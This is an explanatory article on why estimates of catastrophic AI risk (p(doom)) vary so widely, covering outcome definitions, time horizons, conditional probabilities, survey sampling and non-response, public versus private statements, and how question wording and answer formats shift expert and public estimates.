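# Why AI risk scores differ so widely, and how capability and outlook scales distort comparisons

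## What do AI risk scores measure, and how far apart are they?

Many researchers think future artificial intelligence (AI) could kill a large part of humanity or take control of the future away from humans. Many others think this is fantasy. An AI risk score is any number or label that stands for how dangerous a person or group thinks AI is. The best-known kind is p(doom), short for "probability of doom", which is a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Published scores range from roughly zero to roughly one.

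The six figures in the table below illustrate the spread, and three of them come from groups. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which 2,778 authors at leading AI venues answered in October 2023. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated the same risks. Rose Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the answers of 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk.

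The other three figures come from individuals. The columnist Tim Harford reported in September 2026 that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate, had called 10% "not unreasonable". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares the two extremes, held by Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist.

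| Whose figure | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (ESPAI, 2023), median | 5% | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated |
| Superforecasters (XPT, 2022), median | 0.38% | Human extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 |
| AI safety leaders (February 2026), median | 25% | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment | Before 2100 |
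| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | "Doom", with no definition | None stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | Existential catastrophe from AI | None stated |
| Yann LeCun | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe from AI | None stated |

Even among the three group medians, the highest is about 66 times the lowest. But only two of the six lines have a deadline, and those two concern different outcomes. Only Yampolskiy and LeCun seem to be answering the same question.

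An AI risk score can only measure how strongly someone believes an outcome will happen, because there is no record of past civilisations that built advanced AI. An insurer can base the chance of a house fire on a count of past fires. When Hinton gave his 10% estimate, he added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The psychologist Philip Tetlock usually makes vague forecasts testable by defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting, but Harford points out that waiting is of little use when the event is human extinction.

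### Where p(doom) came from

The expression seems to date from 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. It remained insiders' shorthand and something of a dark joke until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, then began to warn the public, and some news outlets explained the term to their readers.

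The term reached a mass audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning and Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Inside a lab, 10% can mean that the technology is unprecedented and nobody knows what will happen, but to everyone else it sounds like a literal one-in-ten chance of extinction.

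### Three kinds of score

A survey estimate is an answer, usually anonymous, to a fixed question put to a defined group. The 5% from ESPAI, for example, came from researchers who anonymously answered an identically worded question.

A stated estimate is a number that a named person gives in public for an outcome they describe in their own words. In a 2023 podcast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation" at 10% to 25%. It is unclear which events would count. Stated estimates also change when others repeat them. Field gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99%, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) as 99.9%, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) as 99.99%. These similar-looking figures imply very different chances of avoiding the outcome, at one in a hundred, one in a thousand and one in ten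 thousand.

An assigned score is a rating that someone else gives a person based on what that person has said. The web page *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* collects quotations from public figures, and its editors turn most of them into labels. They rate Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "Very unlikely". The quotation beneath the label is a 2023 declaration he signed, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The label may match what Altman thinks, but a reader could not infer it from that statement. *A new process for mapping discussions* describes the same procedure for a similar site, where a small team read people's statements and guessed how they would answer. The site's founder concedes that the guesses may be wrong. Brooks and Dupuis (2025), in *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, had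 a language model go through people's tweets and search the web to find a rough p(doom) for each person.

LeCun's line in the table is partly an assigned score, because "effectively zero" is Field's summary. In an October 2023 post, LeCun gave no number and described the risk as "considerably less than most other potential causes of human extinction".

Labels are also hard to compare because they usually form a coarse scale, one with so few steps that different views get the same label. The page that rates Altman puts the ESPAI median, a 5% chance of something like extinction, under "Very unlikely". It gives the same label to the investor Marc Andreessen, who believes the whole idea is confused because AI has no goals and so cannot want to kill anyone.

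### What counts as doom

Speakers use "doom" for at least three outcomes, and each is broader than the last.

Extinction is the narrowest: no humans remain. The XPT's organisers loosened this slightly by counting any fall in the population below 5,000.

Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but lose control of their future for good. Surveys generally ask about "extinction or permanent disempowerment" as a single outcome, so the answer has to be at least as high as it would be for extinction alone. How much higher depends on how the respondent defines disempowerment. Among the AI safety leaders whose answers went into the 25% figure, one put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that such a future might not even be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if today's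 kind of human no longer existed.

Catastrophe is the broadest term because it also includes disasters from which humanity recovers. In the XPT, it meant the death of more than 10% of all people within five years. The superforecasters gave this a 2.13% chance by 2100, compared with 0.38% for extinction, and the AI experts gave 12% compared with 3%. Within each group, with the same deadline, the estimate for catastrophe was therefore four to six times the estimate for extinction. But a definition based on deaths excludes a loss of control that kills no one, which many safety researchers would consider doom. Amodei's wording would presumably cover it.

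### By when, and if what

The time horizon is the period that a probability covers. A longer period can only raise the probability, and for AI the rise is steep. The XPT superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, a 3,800-fold increase from first to last. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI stood out for their long-range forecasts but not for their short-range ones.

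An undated estimate is therefore hard to compare with a dated one. In *FAQ*, Grace defends the ESPAI result by pointing out that anyone who gives 5% for the next hundred years must give at least 5% for all time. By the same logic, a person's undated p(doom) is at least as high as their estimate for any particular date, and may be much higher. Hubinger's "over 10%" covers ten years and Hinton's 10% could cover centuries, so the two may not agree even though their figures are similar.

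A conditional probability is the probability of an outcome if something else happens, such as catastrophe if someone builds superhuman AI. An unconditional probability also takes in the chance that nobody does. If one ignores disasters from weaker systems, the two are related by

P(catastrophe) = P(superhuman AI) × P(catastrophe, given superhuman AI).

Suppose one person thinks superhuman AI has a 10% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe. Another thinks it has a 90% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both have an unconditional p(doom) of 9%, but they would disagree about almost every policy question.

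Real forecasters change their estimates when told to assume a condition. After the XPT, 78 of the superforecasters answered a follow-up survey. Their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225% in the tournament, and it rose to 1% when they were told to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. ESPAI respondents also answered a conditional question. Told to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point, they gave a median probability of 5% to "extremely bad" long-run results such as extinction, so "the ESPAI 5%" can refer to a conditional or an unconditional probability.

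Some risk estimates are conditional on an event that is itself a kind of doom. In the discussion under the survey of AI safety leaders, the researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also mostly agreed with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 9% chance of extinction from a takeover in that period. A journalist could fairly report either 35% or 9% as Shlegeris's p(doom).

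Some of the people most alarmed about AI dislike the single number for a related reason. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, calls the single number defeatist and prefers several probabilities, one for each way society might respond. Someone who thinks the world cannot prevent catastrophe may give the same high figure as someone who thinks it can but won't. People who compile these estimates tend to plot them together even though they know about most of these problems. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* puts everyone on one axis from 0% to 100%, with a note below that conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary.

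### Median and mean

Survey organisers usually summarise the answers with the median, the middle answer when they are sorted, or the mean, their sum divided by the number of answers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 21.6%, mostly because of the 90% answer.

Answers about AI risk have this lopsided shape. The AI safety leaders had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The 1,321 researchers behind the ESPAI figure in the table had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). A separate 655 answered a version limited to the next hundred years, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* quotes only the 14.4%. Comparing that mean with the superforecasters' median of 0.38% makes the ratio between the two groups nearly three times as large as it is when both figures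 are medians.

Respondents within each group disagreed widely, which neither number shows. The researchers' median was 5%, but 47% of them put the chance above 10%. The safety leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

### How capable, and how good

A p(doom) mixes a belief about how powerful AI will become with a belief about how well things will go if it does. Some scales are meant to record these separately. A capability scale records how powerful someone expects AI to become, or how soon. ESPAI's capability question is when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047. An outlook scale records how good or bad someone expects the results to be. On ESPAI's outlook scale, each respondent divided 100% among five steps from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

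The two scales can be combined in a chart. Capability runs from left to right, from AI as a modest tool to AI that does all human work. Outlook runs from bottom to top, from disaster to flourishing. The web page of editors' labels has enough information to place a few people on the chart, if "Will AI automate most human labour?" is used to measure capability and extinction is used to measure a bad outcome. LeCun, rated "Very unlikely" on both, goes to the top left. Elon Musk, with "Little chance" of extinction and "Highly likely" automation, goes to the top right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is rated "Almost certain" on both and goes to the bottom right. LeCun and Musk have similar ratings on extinction but are on opposite sides of the chart because their ratings on automation differ.

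Whether the bottom left corner looks empty depends on what counts as bad. Brooks and Dupuis found a cluster of sceptics on Twitter who doubt that current methods lead to human-level AI and who worry about the bias and labour exploitation they already see. These people sit near LeCun if the vertical axis measures extinction risk, but drop to the bottom if it measures harm in general.

The two axes are also not independent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey, in which experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An expert whose estimate rises with faster progress would be better drawn as a line sloping down to the right than as a dot.

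LeCun's dot is questionable for another reason. The editors based the automation label on a 2023 remark about jobs, in which LeCun said AI would not put many people out of work permanently. On the same page, they quote a November 2024 post in which LeCun predicts superhuman AI that stays under human control. Based on that post, LeCun belongs at the top right, next to Musk.

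## Who answers surveys, and who states a number in public?

ESPAI's organisers choose whom to survey by publication record. For the 2023 round, they emailed everyone whose address they could find who had published in the previous year at five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. According to *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a page by AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, 1,607 of the 20,066 addresses failed. Of the 18,459 people the invitation could have reached, 2,778 (15%) responded.

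The 85% who didn't reply matter if they think differently from those who did. People who fear AI might be keener to answer a survey about it, which would push the median up. To limit this, the organisers told invitees only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". They also paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders, to give people without strong feelings a reason to take part. Grace, who leads the survey, defended these methods in October 2025, pointing out that a similarly sized survey of AI researchers that year had a response rate of 4%, and that rates of around 10% are normal when organisers invite more than 20,000 people.

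No respondent saw the whole questionnaire, because the organisers sent most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. This let them ask about more topics and try several wordings of the same question. The 5% median for extinction or disempowerment therefore comes from only 1,321 people. The rest received a different version of the question rather than skipping it. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page.

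### Would the silent researchers have answered differently?

The organisers compared respondents with non-respondents on details they could look up, such as gender and place of study. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often. Those who did respond gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than other respondents, so correcting for their lower response rate would slightly raise the survey's overall risk estimates.

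Non-respondents' opinions about extinction are harder to check because nobody can look them up. Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts can't be producing that figure. But researchers who find the subject ridiculous and ignore the invitation would be missing from this subgroup too.

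Grace's figures allow a rough estimate of how much such people could shift the median. She knows of a few researchers who declined because of their views, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such researchers might make up roughly 10% of non-respondents, or about 1,570 people. Suppose all of them would have put the risk near zero, and the remaining non-respondents think like the respondents. The median for everyone invited would then be at about the 45th percentile of respondents' answers, which Grace reports is still 5%. The median would fall to the current 25th percentile only if a third of all the researchers invited were sceptics who did not respond.

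### Does ESPAI lean towards alarm?

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers argued that the AI Impacts survey was biased from the start. Part of the complaint is a suspicion that funding influenced the questions. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has come to treat AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons.

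Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone in particular. Much of the money also goes to paying respondents, and it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias that the team secretly wanted. This is a decent answer to the charge that the team bent its results for funders, but a weaker one to the worry that people who already take extinction seriously will write questions that seem natural mainly to people like themselves.

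Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". His main example was that, for some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. The objection is fair for those questions, but the 5% for extinction or disempowerment came from a question without that assumption. Grace also notes that half of the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday risks before they saw any mention of extinction.

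Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He objected that the survey asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Since he answered, his complaint raises doubts about how much thought respondents put into their numbers rather than about who is missing from the sample. Dietterich shares these doubts and suspects that few respondents do a careful risk analysis before answering.

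Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of venues, which leaves out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics of AI where many researchers study harms such as discrimination. These researchers might well give lower probabilities of extinction, although only a survey of them could settle that. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspects that busy senior people often do the same, which would leave the sample too junior.

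### The round from December 2024

Grace's team ran the survey again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team invited 19,874 authors from the same six venues and 2,052 replied, a response rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

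ESPAI is almost certainly the unnamed survey that the commentator Richard Hanania cites as evidence that the field "can't agree on anything". He dates it to December 2024 and gives a median of 10% for "extinction or extreme disempowerment", with a quarter of respondents answering 1% or less and a quarter answering 25% or more. The date, outcome and median match ESPAI. The upper quartile does too, since Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents gave at least 25%.

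The median doubled in 14 months, but opinions probably shifted only modestly. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% until half of them answer 10% or more, and then jump. In 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. In 2024, 51% did so across three versions of the extinction question. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The response rate also fell by a third, so part of the change could reflect a different mix of respondents.

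ESPAI recruits through venues where the leading AI companies publish less and less. Its organisers therefore think the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from those companies, who have seen the newest systems.

### Groups that select themselves

The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders covered people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the study and prevention of existential risk. Few people become leaders in this field without first concluding that the risk is serious, and the organisers warned that their sample leans that way. The published results are also limited to the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. The median of 25% and mean of 34% therefore don't show what AI researchers in general believe.

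They may not even describe the AI safety field very well. In the online discussion of the results, one critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. Another named several groups that an event like this could miss, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An attendee replied that about half of those groups were decently represented. Some of the groups named are more alarmed than the typical invitee, and others are probably less so. A broader guest list would therefore widen the range of answers but might not change the median.

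Studying AI risk closely may make people worried, in which case the 25% deserves extra weight. But people who are already worried may also choose to study it. A survey of people already in the field can't separate these explanations.

A survey group can be unrepresentative even when nobody picks its members, because people choose whether to be there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk, using a question adapted from ESPAI. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The paper lists several possible reasons for the difference, including small changes to the question, a different answer format and two years of AI progress. But people who spend an evening on AI and extinction are not a random sample, and that probably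 accounts for much of the tenfold gap.

Interviews with the staff of AI companies, whom ESPAI has trouble reaching, have a similar problem. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 people and published 12 of them, all with current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges the sample is not representative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and a disproportionate number came from safety teams. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are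 very worried, but they can't show how common that worry is.

### How people get onto the lists

Lists of p(doom) estimates include only people who state a number in public, which most technology executives never do. Lovely's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk* collects remarks by or about ten current and former leaders of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Only Dario Amodei gave a percentage. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that he had never worried about the technology, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Lovely found no public statement from Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. A list of numerical estimates from this group would therefore contain only Amodei's, and Lovely considers him more genuinely worried than any of the Big Tech leaders.

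Amodei has since become reluctant to give a number as well. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in November 2024, he said he had never liked the term and talked about measuring risks as they come up. People who compile these estimates can keep listing his 10% to 25% from 2023, but readers would have no way of knowing whether he still believes it.

Some people refuse to give a number because they think it would be made up. In 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers put it at 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group said that too little is known to make an estimate.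 An average of the numbers would leave that group out, even though "nobody knows" is a substantive answer. Yudkowsky, who is alarmed about AI risk, also avoids giving a percentage, so the people who decline do not all have the same view of the risk.

Striking claims also get more publicity than dull ones. A researcher who thinks the risk is 2% has little reason to announce it, and a newspaper has little reason to print it. By contrast, Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade became international news within days. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger gave it as a personal view and later added that the risk from current models was low. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) credited the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed the deadline to "this decade",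 although the article itself had the correct version.

The attention then drew in other well-known people. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That is a strong statement, but it includes no number to list. Hinton did endorse a number, 10%, and IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* includes a fuller version of his remark, which defines it as the chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years. Shorter quotations omit the outcome and the deadline, which are the same as Hubinger's. Hinton was apparently commenting on a figure already in the news, so treating his and Hubinger's figures as independent estimates would count much the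 same number twice.

The lists also mix famous people with groups that few readers would recognise. A 2024 list from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, included Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, and the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It also had an entry for "AI Safety Researchers", which was the mean answer of 44 people in a 2021 survey.

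### Do people give lower numbers in public?

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, ran the 2021 survey. It grew out of a discussion about whether researchers feel pressure to keep their public estimates low to avoid seeming strange. He sent it to people working on long-term AI questions at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university research centres. One question was how likely the future is to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

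These were high numbers for the time. A commenter who kept a database of published estimates ranked the survey's results about fourth highest out of 15, even though most of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations. This seems to fit the idea that researchers speak more freely when anonymous than in public.

But the same commenter pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys, including one by Grace and her colleagues, had produced notably lower figures than Bensinger's. If anonymity were enough to bring out high estimates, the figures from those surveys should have been high too.

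The mix of respondents explains some of the difference. One of the three earlier surveys went to many of the same organisations as Bensinger's, and its 75 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Its question covered deliberate misuse of AI as well as accidents, so its figures should if anything have been higher than Bensinger's. Among people who named their employer, MIRI staff made up 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey but only 1 of 43 in the other. The five in Bensinger's survey had a mean of 80%. Excluding MIRI staff and everyone who did not name an employer lowers Bensinger's mean from about 40% to 28%, close to the other survey's 23%. The medians remain further apart, at 26% and 10%.

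Respondents knew that Bensinger was asking, and many knew that he thought the risk was high, so some may also have moved towards his view, even though their answers were anonymous. The two surveys offered different ways of answering, which can shift estimates by itself.

There is still some direct testimony that people hold back. One participant in the discussion had twice noticed giving unusually low probabilities for the arrival of powerful AI when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. The same person felt uneasy about entering 65% in a survey they believed was anonymous, because respected colleagues would probably say 10%. After leaving Anthropic, Jacob Coxon said that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. His account is second-hand and he was trying to raise the alarm, but he had worked at two of the companies.

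A good test would ask the same people the same question twice, once under their own names and once anonymously. Comparing public figures with anonymous respondents is no substitute, because the two groups contain different people. The available evidence makes it plausible that some people state lower numbers in public than they would in private, but it doesn't justify adding a standard correction to every public estimate.

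### Who gains from a high or a low number?

People often suspect AI companies of talking up the danger to make their products sound powerful. Van Erven suspects that vague talk of extinction serves to hide more urgent problems. People who work on AI safety also have an interest in the risk seeming high, because it makes their work seem more important. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of Palisade's interviewees, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her salary.

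People have equally good reasons to give a low number. A company that says its technology might kill everyone should expect scrutiny from regulators. Lovely suspects that such pressure explains why Sam Altman's tone changed. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world". In January 2023 his worst case was "lights out for all of us". By the end of that year he said he did not think humanity would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. Lovely links the change to OpenAI's approach to profitability and Altman's growing power. Altman may also have changed his mind, and his public statements fit both explanations.

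People may state a lower number to protect their reputations, even when no money is involved. Calling a strange new danger likely can make someone sound like a crank, while a person who says it is unlikely but worth attention sounds like a careful scientist. Bensinger thought that this had led many scientists to understate the risk of COVID in early 2020. Researchers may also keep a high estimate to themselves because they fear causing panic or badly designed laws. But people whose colleagues are already alarmed probably face the opposite pressure, because a very low number would be awkward to defend.

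The marketing theory explains some statements better than others. An executive who describes future AI as almost unimaginably powerful may well be selling something. The commercial benefit to Anthropic is harder to see when Hubinger writes that researchers have no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. The theory does not explain the ESPAI results, because respondents answered anonymously, the organisers did not pay more for alarming answers, and staff of the leading companies were probably under-represented.

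## How far do wording, answer format and earlier numbers move an estimate?

Small changes to a question can change the numbers, even when the same kind of people answer anonymously. ESPAI's organisers tested this in 2023 by randomly giving each respondent one of three versions of their extinction question. Half got a general version, which asked for the probability that "future AI advances" cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A quarter got a loss-of-control version, which named the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The other quarter got a 100-year version, which added "within the next 100 years" to the general version. Because the versions were assigned at random, the groups should have held similar views on average, so any sizeable difference between their answers probably comes from the wording.

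| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the last column in its text as the share who answered more than 10%, but labels it "10% or higher" in a chart. The chart must be right, at least for the loss-of-control version, because the median answer there is 10%. No more than half of the answers can be above the median, and the column gives 51%.

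Wording moved the mean estimate by at most five percentage points, from 14.4% to 19.4%. Answers varied far more among researchers who saw the same version, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the mean) of 23 points for the general version. Wording had a larger effect on ESPAI's forecasts of when AI will match human workers, shifting them by decades.

The 100-year version should have drawn lower answers than the general one, which has no deadline, but its mean was only slightly lower. Taken at face value, the two means imply that researchers place almost 90% of the risk within the next century. They may believe that, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline, since nobody saw both versions to compare them. The gap is also small enough that it could be chance.

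### Why losing control seemed likelier than AI in general

If humanity goes extinct because it lost control of AI, then AI advances caused the extinction. But AI advances could also cause extinction without a loss of control, for example if terrorists used an obedient AI to design a virus. The loss-of-control version therefore describes a narrower event, which can't be more probable than the broader one. Yet the people who saw that version gave higher answers by every measure in the table. With groups of this size, chance would produce a gap this large between the means in fewer than one survey in a hundred. In ESPAI's 2022 round, with roughly 150 people per version, the medians were also 5% for the broader version and 10% for the loss-of-control version.

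The most likely explanation is the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a broader event that includes it. The blog post *odds guessing experiment* (2008) repeats two results from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who demonstrated the fallacy in the early 1980s. In one, forecasting experts gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, but a 0.47% chance that this would happen together with a Russian invasion of Poland. In the other, people gave a 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California that caused a deadly flood, but only 2.2% to a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

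In both cases the extra detail gives a cause, which makes the outcome easier to picture. Tim van Erven objected to the general extinction question because it gives none. A respondent who can't think of a way for "AI advances" to kill everyone may answer 1%, then answer 10% when a more detailed question suggests one.

Some respondents may also have read the loss-of-control version as a conditional question. Its wording nearly takes it for granted that humans will be unable to control advanced AI, so it is easy to read as "if humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?" Most people would give that a higher probability. ESPAI's results can't separate this misreading from the conjunction fallacy.

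Whatever the cause, the doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, as it did between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. The share of people answering 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%.

### Percentages and odds

Changing the answer format has had a far larger effect, though so far only among the public. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample about the same risks, but first showed them ten known probabilities and then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

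The median estimate for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

Most respondents probably had no number in mind, only a feeling such as "possible but very unlikely", which they turned into whatever number seemed natural in the format they were given. People mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, where 2% is about as low as numbers go, and long odds in lotteries, where one in a million is ordinary. We therefore shouldn't treat the tiny estimate as the public's real one. Taken literally, 1 in 15 million means that the end of humanity this century is 50 times less likely than one particular person dying from lightning, and few people can have made that comparison and agreed with it.

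The median for AI was a similar fraction of the median for all causes in both formats, two-fifths in percentages and half in odds. Respondents seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other threats to humanity, even though they had almost no idea of the absolute size of either risk.

The follow-up both introduced odds and added a list of examples, so it can't show which mattered more. The examples may well have accounted for much of the change, as the median for extinction ended up just beyond the example of a newborn becoming president. A commenter in an online discussion of the result proposed testing the two changes separately. One group would see the rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%. Another would see odds for only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

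In November 2025 a critic of LEAP, the institute's repeated expert survey, cited the 750,000-fold gap as proof that a question's wording can enormously distort its answers. One of LEAP's researchers, writing personally rather than for the institute, replied that this mixed up two problems. The researcher sees framing as mainly a matter of how a question is phrased, and the gap as a
result of the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities. The distinction has some merit, because someone who believes the risk is 20% can write "20%" or "1 in 5" with equal ease, so the answer format should matter mainly for people who think the risk is far below 1%. Under either explanation, though, a reader who sees a median of 2% can't tell whether respondents believed 2% or meant "almost nothing".

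It is unclear how far any of this applies to experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says a similar effect might apply to ESPAI's respondents, though their training with numbers may protect them. It also reports that researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. If high answers came only from unfamiliarity with small probabilities, more thought should have lowered them. But this comparison is weak evidence, because people who are already worried probably think about the subject more.

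Another member of the institute's staff said the size of the gap had surprised the team, but they expected it to be smaller among the XPT's participants because the experts mostly had views already and superforecasters have practice with probabilities. The superforecasters' own answers support this to some extent. They put extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, so they weren't thinking only in whole percentages. But a smaller effect could still be very large. If asking for odds lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, a median of 2% would become 1 in 50,000.

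### Asking without mentioning extinction

All these questions mention extinction. When asked an open question instead, very few AI researchers bring the subject up themselves. *What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), reports on a survey that their team at University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI-related papers online, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

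O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, less often than malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). The team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and that public debate gives extinction too much prominence.

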